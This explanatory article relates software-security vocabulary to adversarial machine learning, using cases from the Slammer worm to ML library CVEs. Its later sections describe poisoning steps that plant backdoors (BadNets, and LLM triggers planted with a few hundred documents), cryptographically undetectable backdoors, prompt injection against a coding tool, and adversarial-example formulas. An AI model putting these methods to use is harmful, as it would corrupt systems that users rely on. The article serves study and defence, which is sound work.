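# Software security terms such as "exploit" and "vulnerability" in adversarial machine learning

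## What do "vulnerability" and "exploit" mean in software security, and what is an attack on a model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. A machine-learning model is software that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, such as a spam filter, a program that recognises road signs, or a chatbot. Attackers can deliberately make these models fail in odd ways. Researchers in the field took much of their vocabulary, including "vulnerability", "exploit", "patch", "backdoor", "injection" and "red team", from software security, an older field that deals with the misuse of computer programs.

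A security team that hears of a vulnerability in one of its products expects a reference number, a severity score, a list of affected versions and, before long, a patch. Whether it should expect the same for a flaw in a model depends on what terms like "vulnerability" and "exploit" meant before anyone applied them to models. The terms are easiest to explain using a single flaw as an example.

### One flaw, from the missing check to the patch

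Microsoft's database program SQL Server 2000 included a helper called the Resolution Service, which waited for messages on UDP port 1434. UDP sends a single packet of data to a computer without first opening a connection, and the port number determines which program receives it. When a message began with the byte 4, the service used the text after that byte to build the name of an entry in the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. It wrote this name into a buffer, a stretch of memory that holds a fixed number of bytes, without checking whether the name would fit.

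The missing bounds check is a *weakness*, meaning a general type of flaw rather than a flaw in one particular program. Programmers have made this mistake in a great many products.

The mistake was serious because the buffer sat on the stack, the area of memory where a running program keeps the temporary data of each function. The stack also holds return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue once the current function ends. A name too long for the buffer ran past its end and overwrote whatever came next, including the return address. A sender could therefore choose the extra bytes to supply a return address that pointed back into the message, and the processor would run the message as if it were part of SQL Server.

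The *vulnerability* is this weakness as it occurred in a particular product, SQL Server 2000, and its smaller version, Microsoft Desktop Engine 2000, when neither Microsoft's patches nor its third service pack was installed. The public entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2002-0649* (2002), covers two attacks. One uses the overflow just described, and the other starts with the byte 8 and corrupts the heap, a different area of memory. Either could let a remote attacker crash the service or run code on the machine.

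The *exploit* was one packet. *Slammer* (2023), a retrospective by APNIC, the internet registry for the Asia-Pacific region, gives the size of its payload as 376 bytes. The payload held the overlong name, the false return address and a program that sent copies of the packet to other machines.

The *attack* started shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic, a compromised machine sent the packet to random addresses, and any vulnerable machine that received it began to do the same. One packet was enough to infect a machine, and the sender didn't need a reply, so an infected server could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the worm doubled in size every 8.5 seconds at first and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable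 hosts within ten minutes. It infected roughly 75,000 machines by APNIC's count, and the traffic brought many networks to a halt.

Microsoft had issued the fix in 2002, months before the worm appeared. The flaw was therefore not a zero-day vulnerability as *Explaining Security Lingo*, a glossary from the Linux supplier Red Hat, uses the term, because a zero-day becomes public while no patch exists. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that handles vulnerability reports, distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. Microsoft could repair the product once, but each owner had to repair their own copy, and the worm found so many victims because tens of thousands had not. CERT/CC also points out that a product may be vulnerable while some copies of it are safe, because the flaw needs a configuration that those copies don't have.

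An owner who couldn't patch in time could instead block traffic to UDP port 1434 at the edge of the network, which is a *mitigation*. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the vulnerable system, from a mitigation, which reduces the impact but leaves the vulnerable code in place. Its examples of mitigation include filters on input and traffic. Blocking the port didn't remove the overflow, and a single infected laptop inside the building could still reach it. A filter can also be too specific. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise by their size, but a rule that dropped only packets of that size would have missed a version of the worm one byte longer.

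An exploit is different from an attack, though people often confuse the two. CERT/CC's *Exploits, Malware, and Incidents* defines an exploit as software that uses a vulnerability to achieve some effect, sometimes only to prove that the vulnerability exists. In looser use, the word also covers an input or a method. An attack is an act against somebody. The ISO 27000 standard, quoted in O'Reilly's *Terms and Definitions*, defines it as any attempt to destroy, expose, alter, disable or steal an asset, or to access or use it without authorization. A researcher can therefore run an exploit on her own test machine without attacking anyone, and a thief who logs in with a stolen password is carrying out an attack even though he uses no exploit.

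### The policy behind the word "vulnerability"

SQL Server ran code that arrived over the network, which remote administration tools do all the time. Its behaviour was wrong because strangers were not supposed to run programs on somebody's database server. That rule is a *security policy*, a statement, written or implied, of what a system must never allow and to whom. Few owners had probably written this one down, because they hardly needed to.

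CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* defines a vulnerability as a "set of conditions or behaviors" that makes it possible to violate a security policy, whether somebody has stated that policy or it is only implied. The definition doesn't require a programming error. CERT/CC lists software defects as one possible cause, along with configuration and design decisions, unexpected interactions between systems, and changes in the environment. Spring and colleagues give the example of a Linux machine on which a careless administrator has made a system directory writable by every user. The machine is vulnerable even though its software works as its makers intended.

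Whether a behaviour is a vulnerability therefore can't be decided without a policy, at least an implied one, and the same behaviour can be a vulnerability in one place and not in another. For example, security researchers sometimes put an unpatched server on the internet as bait, to see who breaks in and how. The server has the same missing check as other unpatched servers, but its owner's policy is to let strangers in. By the CERT/CC definition, an intrusion doesn't violate that policy unless the intruder uses the server to attack a third party, which the owner presumably forbids.

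Where nobody has written a policy, security practitioners usually fall back on three guarantees, abbreviated as CIA. *Position* (Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues, 2024) summarises the ISO definitions. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorized people or processes, integrity means that the system is accurate and complete, and availability means that authorized users can reach and use it on demand. Slammer broke integrity by running foreign code inside the database program, and it broke availability on a large scale by flooding networks. It stole nothing; CAIDA found no payload apart from the search for new hosts. But an attacker could have used the same overflow to steal data, which is why people who rate vulnerabilities consider what a flaw permits as well as what one worm did with it.

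The ISO/IEC standard *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018) describes a vulnerability as a behaviour or set of conditions that violates a security policy, which is nearly the same wording that CERT/CC uses.

The most common definition on *vulnerability*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), starts from a flaw. It defines a vulnerability as a "weakness in an information system, system security procedures, internal controls, or implementation" that a threat source could exploit or trigger. This definition doesn't mention security policy, but several of the more than fifteen other wordings on the page, all taken from NIST publications, do. Another of these wordings is just "the inability to withstand adversity". The European Union's NIS 2 directive, as quoted in CIPedia's *Vulnerability*, also starts from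 a flaw, defining a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit.

The third definition is used to assign public numbers to vulnerabilities. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program assigns these numbers through several kinds of authorised organisation, many of them software suppliers. Its current rules, the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), took effect on 25 August 2026 and give two definitions separated by a semicolon. The first is "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is the CERT/CC definition. The text doesn't specify whether an issue must satisfy both or only one. In practice, the people who assign numbers rely mostly on a series of more specific rules, and they have a good deal of discretion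 in applying them.

The three wordings give the following results for some cases. These results are interpretations, and a few are open to dispute.

| Case | CERT/CC (policy) | CVE rules (product, plus policy) | NIST's common wording (weakness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQL Server's missing bounds check | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator makes a system directory writable by everyone | Yes | No: an authorised user changed the configuration | Yes |
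| A help desk resets passwords for anyone who phones | Yes, on the wording | No: there is no product | Yes: a weak procedure |
| A bug lets users crash their own copy of a program and affects nobody else | No: it violates no policy | No: it has no security impact | Arguably yes |
| A flood of ordinary traffic overwhelms a server | Yes, if the policy promises availability | Normally no, unless the server lacks common defences | Only if some weakness made it easier |
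| The supplier declares a doubtful issue to be a vulnerability | Only if it allows a policy violation | Normally yes | Only if there is a weakness |

The CVE rules are the most permissive of the three only in the last row. If a supplier decides that its own product has a vulnerability, other numbering authorities should agree, and an authority that can't decide after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a number. In most other respects the CVE rules are the strictest, because the program exists to track products that many people have installed.

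Of the three definitions, CERT/CC's fits machine learning best because it doesn't require anyone to find a defect inside the model. It does require someone to state what the model must not allow, which may be harder than finding a defect.

### Numbers, types and scores

Three public schemes are used to number, classify and score vulnerabilities, and newcomers often confuse them. The entry for the Slammer flaw uses all three: the number CVE-2002-0649, the type CWE-119 and a severity score of 7.5.

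A CVE identifier is a name that lets a supplier, a researcher and a customer be sure they mean the same vulnerability, which is difficult when a product has hundreds. The program began in 1999 with about 1,500 numbers and had issued about 140,000 by August 2020, according to Spring and colleagues, who also describe what now depends on them. The US National Vulnerability Database includes only entries with a CVE number. Commercial scanners identify which version of a program a machine is running and look up the numbers recorded against it. An organisation that promises to patch "all known vulnerabilities" has in effect promised to patch only the numbered ones. Many real vulnerabilities never get a number, such as wrong file permissions on one company's server.

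An entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names a type of mistake, such as "buffer overflow", and any number of CVE identifiers can be examples of that type. The entries form a hierarchy under ten very general headings. They are meant to help developers avoid a whole class of errors, whereas a CVE identifier helps people who run software deal with a single error.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the technical severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10, so that a team with a hundred vulnerabilities can decide which to address first. The score does not measure the damage done. The flaw behind what Moore and colleagues called the fastest computer worm in history has a score of 7.5 in INCIBE's entry, which is "high" under the second version of CVSS but well below the maximum.

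### What a model is, and how people attack one

So far this section has discussed programs that people write, but a machine-learning model is made differently. Bieringer and colleagues use the ISO definition of a model as a mathematical construct that generates an inference or prediction from input data, and they admit that this is too narrow to describe artificial intelligence as a whole. Here it is enough to think of a model as a function with many adjustable numbers.

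Call the function f, its input x, and the adjustable numbers θ. These numbers are the *parameters*. For a program that recognises road signs, x is the list of pixel values in a photograph, and f(x; θ) is a list of probabilities, one for each kind of sign. At first the parameters are more or less random and the answers are useless. The developers then collect n photographs x₁ to xₙ together with the right answers y₁ to yₙ, which they call *labels*, and choose a *loss* L, a number that is large when an answer is far from the label. *Training* is the search for parameters that make the average loss small:

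minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) ]

A computer does this by repeatedly adjusting the parameters slightly, each time in the direction that reduces the loss. Large models have billions of parameters. A language model, the kind behind chatbots, is trained the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word or part of a word as the label. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. The text that a user or an application gives it is called the *prompt*.

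No programmer wrote a rule that a red octagon is a stop sign. The code multiplies and adds, and it may contain no errors. When the model misclassifies a stop sign, the cause is the combined effect of all its parameters on that photograph. An engineer who searched the source code for the mistake, as Microsoft's engineers could, would find nothing to correct.

Attacks on models fall into two groups according to when they happen. During training, attackers act through the data, because the data determines the model's parameters. *Poisoning* is tampering with training data to change what the model learns. The attacker may only want to make the model worse, or may want to plant a *backdoor*, a learned response to a trigger that the attacker chose.

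Attacks on a model in use work through its input and leave its parameters unchanged. An *adversarial example* is an input deliberately altered to make a trained model get it wrong, often by a change too small for a person to notice. *Prompt injection* means placing instructions in content that an application passes to a language model, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them. An attacker can also send a model many questions and train a copy on the answers, which is called *model stealing*.

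Bieringer and colleagues fit such attacks into the CIA scheme fairly easily. Altered inputs damage integrity, stealing a model damages the owner's confidentiality, and poisoning damages integrity or, if performance drops far enough, availability. The three guarantees therefore seem to apply to models too. But they are general enough to cover nearly every kind of harm, so this doesn't show that more specific terms like "vulnerability" and "exploit" also apply.

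In security, an "attack" is an act against a system, with a victim. In their papers, machine-learning researchers often use the word for an algorithm that produces harmful inputs, which they run against their own copy of a model. The closest equivalent for Slammer would be a program that writes worms.

### What the software words take for granted

The vocabulary suits Slammer so well because of several facts about the case that nobody had any reason to remark on in 2003.

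The defect was in a specific place in the code, where an engineer could find the instruction that copied the name into the buffer and see that no check came before it. The CVE numbering rules depend on flaws of this sort. A CVE record must include at least one affected product and a type or cause, and whether two flaws get separate numbers depends largely on whether someone could fix one without fixing the other. That test is hard to state unless the flaws are distinct and in different places.

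Everyone also agreed on the policy that strangers should not be able to run code on a company's database server. And the product had an owner, since Microsoft had written SQL Server and could change it, and its customers would install the change. The CVE Program assumes that such an owner exists when it gives the organisation with the most appropriate scope, often the supplier, the first chance to assign a CVE number to a flaw. If that organisation declines, or does not respond within 72 hours of the flaw becoming public, the decision passes to others.

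The failure was also repeatable. The same packet took over one unpatched server after another, so anyone could use it to check the report and then to test the patch. Exploits for current software are less reliable because operating systems now randomize memory addresses, but an engineer with a test machine can usually still reproduce the underlying fault.

Finally, the flaw was easy to fix. A check on the length of the name prevented the overflow completely and did not affect legitimate users, who had no reason to send names that long.

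Software security has dealt with some vulnerabilities that were not in any particular line of code. MD5 is a mathematical procedure that condenses a file into a short fingerprint, and cryptographers learned to construct pairs of different files with the same fingerprint. This flaw has a CVE number, CVE-2004-2761, but no patch to any one program could fix it, so the remedy was to stop using MD5. Spring and colleagues class it as an algorithm-level vulnerability and note that such cases have become rare in traditional computing, putting the last one at around 2008. The software vocabulary could accommodate exceptions like MD5 because there were so few of them. With trained models, a flaw that sits in no particular line of code may well be the normal case.

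## Which flaws in machine-learning systems are ordinary software vulnerabilities?

A trained model may contain no faulty code, but it depends on other programs to load its file, prepare its inputs, do the arithmetic and act on its outputs. These programs contain the same kinds of mistakes as other software, and the terms used in the Slammer case apply to those flaws unchanged.

In April 2026, MITRE, which maintains the CWE list, added a category called *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*. It lists types of mistake, such as command injection and missing authorization, that occur in AI products and in most other software. According to its notes, many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities result from such weaknesses, though MITRE gives no figure.

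### Faults in the library, the file loader and the tool

TensorFlow is Google's library for building and running models. Its XLA compiler translates a model's calculations into fast machine code. *CVE-2018-10055 Detail* (2019), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), reports that a specially made configuration file could cause invalid memory access or a buffer overflow in this compiler before version 1.7.1. The program could then crash or leak other data from its memory. INCIBE's *CVE-2018-10055* (2019) files the flaw under CWE-119, the same type as the one Slammer used. The flaw broke an equally obvious policy, that a file from a stranger must not crash the program or expose what else is in memory. Version 1.7.1 fixed the flaw, which did not involve a trained model.

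A later TensorFlow flaw involves a model but does not depend on anything the model learned. The people who reported it built a model with a single Convolution3DTranspose layer. As GitLab's *CVE-2023-25661* (2023) explains, the model worked on expected inputs but crashed on an input with a dimension of size zero. The input failed a check inside the library, and the failed check stopped the whole program instead of rejecting one request. This violates an availability policy, under which one customer of a cloud service should not be able to shut it down for everyone else. NVD's *CVE-2023-25661 Detail* gives version 2.11.1 as the fix and lists no workaround. The flaw is in the library, although NVD describes the input as crashing "a tensorflow model". Retraining the model would not have helped, because the size of the input fails the check whatever the parameters are.

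Model files are a more serious problem. Developers share a model by saving its parameters to a file, and many Python programmers have done this with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can include function calls. An attacker can therefore write a file that runs a command on the machine of anyone who loads it. The model in the file may still work normally, so the victim has no reason to be suspicious.

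MITRE calls this weakness "Deserialization of Untrusted Data" (CWE-502). Python's documentation warns programmers not to load pickle files they don't trust, so the vulnerability is usually in the product that loads them anyway. The relevant security policy is that downloading a model doesn't give its author the right to run programs on the downloader's computer. The security company Expel lists two examples in software from Hugging Face, a platform where people share models: CVE-2024-11392 in its Transformers library, and CVE-2026-25874 in its robotics software, LeRobot, which accepted pickle data over the network from anyone who could reach it. Newer versions fix both. Expel also recommends replacing pickle, and the PyTorch loading function torch.load, with a format such as safetensors, which stores the numbers and a description of their layout and has no instruction for calling a function.

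The third kind of program is the tool that acts on a model's answers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, uses a language model to write commands and runs them on a developer's computer after asking the developer to confirm. OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34* (2025), the public advisory for CVE-2025-54795, describes a command-parsing error that let an untrusted command run without that confirmation. The advisory's title mentions echo, a command that only prints text. In a typical flaw of this type, a program approves a line because it starts with a harmless command, and a second command later in the line then runs as well. The advisory gives no details, so the actual error may have been different.

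In this case the policy was explicit, because the confirmation prompt displayed it. Version 1.0.20 contained the fix, and Anthropic later forced every copy older than 1.0.24 to update. The Slammer worm would have infected few machines if Microsoft had been able to force updates in 2002.

To exploit the flaw reliably, an attacker had to plant text in the material the model reads. This step, prompt injection, leads the model to propose a command, and the parsing error then lets the command run without approval. The CVE number and the fix cover only the parsing error. After the update, planted text might still lead the model to propose a harmful command, but the developer would see it before it ran. Expel likewise says that all of Claude's exposure to CVE-numbered flaws is in the tools around the model.

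Attackers seem to have used few of these flaws so far. Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2 percent of the more than 1,250 numbered vulnerabilities it examined in AI products. That evidence includes published demonstration code and forecasts as well as real attacks, so the share used against victims may be smaller.

### Bugs that only make the answer wrong

All the flaws described so far lead to a crash, a leak or an attacker's code running on someone's machine. A bug in a machine-learning program can also change a prediction and have no other visible effect. In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for bugs like this in widely used open-source software.

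Stevens and colleagues define an exploit as "a piece of code aiming to subvert the intended functionality of software", and for machine learning they narrow the aim to corrupting a program's outputs or stopping it from working. Unlike CERT/CC's definition, theirs doesn't mention a vulnerability. Read loosely, it would cover an adversarial example, which also corrupts an output. They exclude adversarial examples separately, by stating that they do not address the limitations of learning algorithms. They were looking for implementation mistakes, where the code does something other than what the algorithm prescribes.

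Bugs of this kind are hard to find with the usual tools. A *fuzzer* runs a program on a huge number of altered inputs and records the ones that crash it, but a program that gives a wrong answer doesn't crash. The team's solution, which they call steered fuzzing, was to turn the wrong answer into a crash. On OpenCV, a library for image recognition, it worked like this:

1. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV correctly found a face.
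2. They changed the program so that a genuine crash while reading an image looked like a normal exit, which made the fuzzer ignore it.
3. After the face-detection step they added a few lines that deliberately crashed the program if it had found no face.
4. They let the fuzzer alter the photograph until the program "crashed".

After 10.1 million alterations, the fuzzer produced a picture in which OpenCV found no face, although Google Photos displayed it as an obvious portrait. The cause was a bug in OpenCV's code for turning a JPEG file into pixels. The method produced such pictures in all five trials.

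An adversarial example can also make the program miss a face, but it does so even though the model receives the pixels that a person would see. In the OpenCV case, the model received garbled pixels, for which "no face" may have been a reasonable answer. The OpenCV attack doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it works on the first attempt and would probably work on a better-trained model too. An engineer can fix the flaw by correcting the code that reads JPEG files.

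Stevens and colleagues found seven bugs in total. Two of the programs are Malheur, which groups samples of malicious software by their behaviour, and libarchive, the library Malheur uses to open compressed files.

| Where | Flaw | What an attacker could do | CVE number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Run code | CVE-2016-1516 |
| OpenCV | Memory corruption | Crash the program | CVE-2016-1517 |
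| OpenCV | Wrong rendering of some images | Hide a face | None |
| libarchive | Memory corruption | Run code | CVE-2016-1541 |
| Malheur | Unsafe bounds check | Change how samples are grouped | None |
| Malheur | Loss of numerical precision | Nothing that the team could demonstrate | None |
| scikit-learn | Loss of numerical precision | Cause wrong predictions | None |

The CVE numbers went to the bugs that let an attacker run code or crash a program. Bugs that only made the answer wrong got none, and the maintainers declined to fix many of them. The most striking case is a faulty bounds check in Malheur, which let a corrupted archive overwrite the table of measurements that Malheur keeps in memory, including the rows for files that other people had supplied. An attacker with one malicious program could therefore change how Malheur sorted everybody else's, though the team's demonstration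 ran with memory randomization switched off. The weakness is similar to the one in SQL Server, and Malheur's maintainer fixed it, but it never got a CVE number.

The bug in the malware-analysis tool was a vulnerability by the CERT/CC definition, because anyone who runs such a tool has an implied policy that malware authors must not control the results. It would probably also qualify under today's CVE rules, which count harm to integrity. Seven bugs are a small sample, and the paper doesn't explain who withheld the CVE numbers or why. Still, the pattern suggests that in 2016 the people handling reports looked for the usual effects of an exploit and didn't count a wrong prediction as one of them.

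Checking every image with a standard Python imaging library before passing it to OpenCV stopped all but 7 of the 3,197 crashing images the team had collected. But it did not stop the images that hid a face, because those were valid JPEG files.

### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

In software, a backdoor is hidden access or code that someone put there on purpose, such as a password that always works. People use "backdoored model" for two things that have little in common technically.

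A malicious instruction in a model's pickle file is a backdoor in the software sense. The instruction runs when somebody loads the file, and it can do whatever that person's account can do. A reviewer can find the suspicious call by listing the file's instructions without executing them, then delete it and still have a working model.

The phrase can also mean a model whose parameters make it give an answer chosen by the attacker when a trigger appears in its input. The model behaves normally otherwise. Its file may contain only numbers, in a safe format, and pass every scan for code, and loading it does no harm. The attacker can only cause wrong answers, but these can be dangerous if the model steers a car.

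*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed how to make such a model. In its scenario, a user pays an outside company to train a network. The user specifies the network's structure, gets the parameters back, and accepts them if the network is accurate enough on photographs the company has never seen. A dishonest company can't add a trigger detector as an extra component, because the user would notice the changed structure. It has to find parameters that make the agreed structure both classify photographs and detect the trigger.

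The simplest demonstration uses a network that reads handwritten digits:

1. The attacker picks a trigger, such as one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the ordinary images.
2. The attacker copies some of the training images, adds the bright pixel to each copy and gives it a false label. A 7 with the pixel might get the label 3.
3. The copies go into the training set next to the honest images.
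4. Training runs as usual.

In the notation used earlier for training, with m doctored copies x′₁ to x′ₘ and false labels t₁ to tₘ, the computer now solves this problem:

minimise over θ: (1/(n + m)) · [ L(f(x₁; θ), y₁) + … + L(f(xₙ; θ), yₙ) + L(f(x′₁; θ), t₁) + … + L(f(x′ₘ; θ), tₘ) ]

The whole sum is small only if the parameters give the right digit for an ordinary image and the false digit when the bright pixel is present. The training procedure treats the bright pixel as another useful feature, like the loop in a 9. The training code contains no error, and the attacker doesn't need to know which parameters will produce this behavior.

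Gu and colleagues tested all 90 ways of making the network read one digit as another. On ordinary images, the error rate was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained without doctored images, which read 99.5 percent of digits correctly. On images with the pixel, the network gave the attacker's answer at least 99.91 percent of the time. A related attack, which made the network read every digit as the next one up, worked with as little as 10 percent of the training set doctored.

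They then used photographs of American traffic signs, with a sticker the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified more than 90 percent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. They also put a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence. With a yellow square as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0 to 89.3 percent, a difference that few customers would notice. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, it fell to 87.1 percent, and accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, so a customer who checked each type of sign might have become suspicious.

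The backdoor also partly survived retraining. Developers often take a finished network and retrain its last layers for a related task, which takes much less computation than training from scratch. When Gu and colleagues did this with Swedish signs, the new network correctly classified 74.9 percent of clean signs and 61.6 percent of signs with the sticker. A network without the backdoor correctly classified 70.2 percent of signs with the sticker. By multiplying the connections to certain neurons by 20 before handing the network over, the attacker could reduce the 61.6 percent to 45.1 percent, but this also lowered accuracy on clean signs.

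### Trust in the supplier, and in the data

Much of what security people know about software backdoors also applies to backdoored neural networks. Someone planted the backdoor deliberately and against the owner's wishes, so nobody needs to argue about whether a security policy forbids the result. The hidden function runs when it receives a signal that only the attacker is supposed to know, and normal testing misses the function. The victim's exposure also depends on where the network came from, as with any program from an outside supplier.

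Gu and colleagues examined that last point in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection of ready-made models. Downloaders can use a *hash*, a file's fingerprint such as an MD5 checksum, to check that nobody altered the file in transit. The listings for 22 models had no hash. One popular model had a hash that didn't match its file, and none of the 24 comments on its page mentioned this. Gu and colleagues suspected that its author had forgotten to update the hash, but a file replaced by an attacker would have looked the same to users. Drawing on software security, they recommended that users get models from trusted sources, over channels that protect files from tampering, and that repositories require digital signatures. As with programs, a signature can show who supplied the file but not whether the supplier was honest.

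An honest supplier may still deliver a language model with a backdoor, because developers train these models on huge amounts of text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of that text, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of genuine text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random gibberish.

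The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents in the training data and hardly on their share of the total. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training data.

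Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because it is easy to measure during training, but it is a nuisance at worst. They found the same dependence on the absolute number of poisoned examples when they retrained a finished model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. In another test, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. Somewhat reassuringly, further training on clean text slowly weakened that backdoor, though at a rate that varied in ways they couldn't explain. The experiments assume that the poisoned documents get into the training set, and the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters.

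### Looking for a backdoor that has no code

With a software backdoor, an investigator can compare versions of the source code, ask who added a suspicious line, and delete it. A learned trigger has no such line, because a BadNet has the same structure as a network without the trigger and differs only in the values of its parameters.

In the traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger, a sticker, was in the picture. They found these neurons by comparing pictures with and without the sticker, which they could do easily because they had chosen it themselves. For people who don't know the trigger, they could only suggest looking at parts of the network that stay inactive during normal tests, and they expected detection to be difficult.

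*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses cryptography to prove that a dishonest trainer can sometimes hide a backdoor from any practical test. In its example, a bank orders a model for approving loans, and the trainer keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can get any application approved by making tiny changes to it, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount.

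One method of planting a backdoor works on any model and uses digital signatures, which are easy to check but practically impossible to forge without the key. The altered model checks whether the input contains a valid signature and changes its answer if it does. Someone who can only send inputs and read the answers has practically no chance of finding an input on which the altered model and the original disagree, because that would require forging a signature. Someone who can inspect the model's internals might still notice the signature check.

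In their other method, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers with which training starts. Even if the bank inspects the parameters, the data and the random numbers, it cannot tell the model from a clean one unless it can solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model, those built on random features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The paper leaves open whether a trainer could do the same to the much larger networks in common use.

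Someone who trains a model has more power than someone who only plants documents on the web. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could produce a backdoor this well hidden, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. If an attacker plants a trigger purely through the labels of the training examples, as in BadNets, the training procedure must learn from those examples to tell triggers from ordinary inputs. A defender with full access to the model and an equal number of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule about equally well. Training therefore can't plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In Kaneko's tests on four language models, reconstruction succeeded in exactly the cases where planting did.

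The proof doesn't contradict the work of Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the trainer tampers with the random numbers or the model itself and leaves the labels alone. It is also of limited use to a defender, because reconstructing a trigger is a different task from detecting that a model has one, and the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger to begin with. Those may come from an attack that has already happened, or from a program that searches the model for likely triggers. Kaneko found that one such search method could supply usable examples for a family of fairly simple triggers, but the number of examples needed grew as the triggers became more complex.

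## Is an adversarial example an exploit, and of what vulnerability?

To plant a backdoor, someone has to tamper with a model before its owner starts using it. An adversarial example works even on models that honest developers trained on untampered data, because the attacker changes only the input. The effect occurs in classifiers simple enough to check by hand, as well as in large networks, where it seems mysterious.

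### A thousand small changes

Suppose a program sorts photographs into cats and dogs using 1,000 features, which are numbers such as the brightness of a pixel. It multiplies each feature by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, then adds up the results to get a score. If the score is above zero, it labels the photograph "cat". One photograph of a cat has a score of +1.5, so the program labels it correctly.

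An attacker who knows the weights lowers each feature that has a positive weight by 0.02 and raises each feature that has a negative weight by 0.02. Every one of these changes lowers the score by 0.002. Together they lower it by

0.02 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 2.0

The score falls from +1.5 to −0.5, and the program labels the image "dog". On a brightness scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), no pixel changes by more than 0.02.

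The attack depends on the number of features. With 100 of them, the same changes would lower the score by only 0.2 and the answer would still be "cat". *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that if each of n features moves by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the score changes by ε × m × n. Photographs have a great many pixels, so a tiny change to each one can add up to a large change in the score.

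Random noise changes the score far less. If each feature moved up or down by 0.02 at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.06. Testing the program on grainy photographs would therefore not reveal the problem.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the attack on a real linear model that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 percent. When they changed every pixel's value by 0.25, the error rate rose to 99 percent. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

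A neural network has no single list of weights to push against, so the attacker calculates the direction for each input separately:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

As in training, y is the correct label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇ₓ L has one entry for each feature, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that feature increases. The attacker keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every feature by ε in the direction that increases the loss. Training uses much the same calculation to adjust the parameters instead. With ε = 0.007, roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, the formula changed how GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network, classified a photograph. Stronger attacks repeat the step several times.

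Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. Their attack formula works whether or not this explanation is right, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against the explanation. The networks in that study were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions.

### An exploit in search of a vulnerability

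An adversarial example fits the word "exploit", at least in the looser sense that includes inputs. Like the Slammer packet, it is an input designed to get a result the system's owner does not want. The same packet worked on every unpatched server, while the gradient-sign formula produces a different change for each photograph. The packet also gave its sender control of the machine, while an adversarial example only causes a wrong answer. But an exploit doesn't have to run code, and an input that merely crashes a server counts as one.

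The vulnerability that the exploit uses is harder to identify. It could be in the model's parameters, the training algorithm, the data, the task itself or the deployment that relies on the model's output.

In the cat-and-dog example, the vulnerability isn't a single wrong weight, although the attack is calculated from the weights. Each weight contributes 0.002 to the fall of 2.0, and the attack would still succeed if an engineer deleted any one of them. Halving all the weights wouldn't stop the attack either, because the score would start at +0.75 and the attack would lower it by 1.0, to -0.25.

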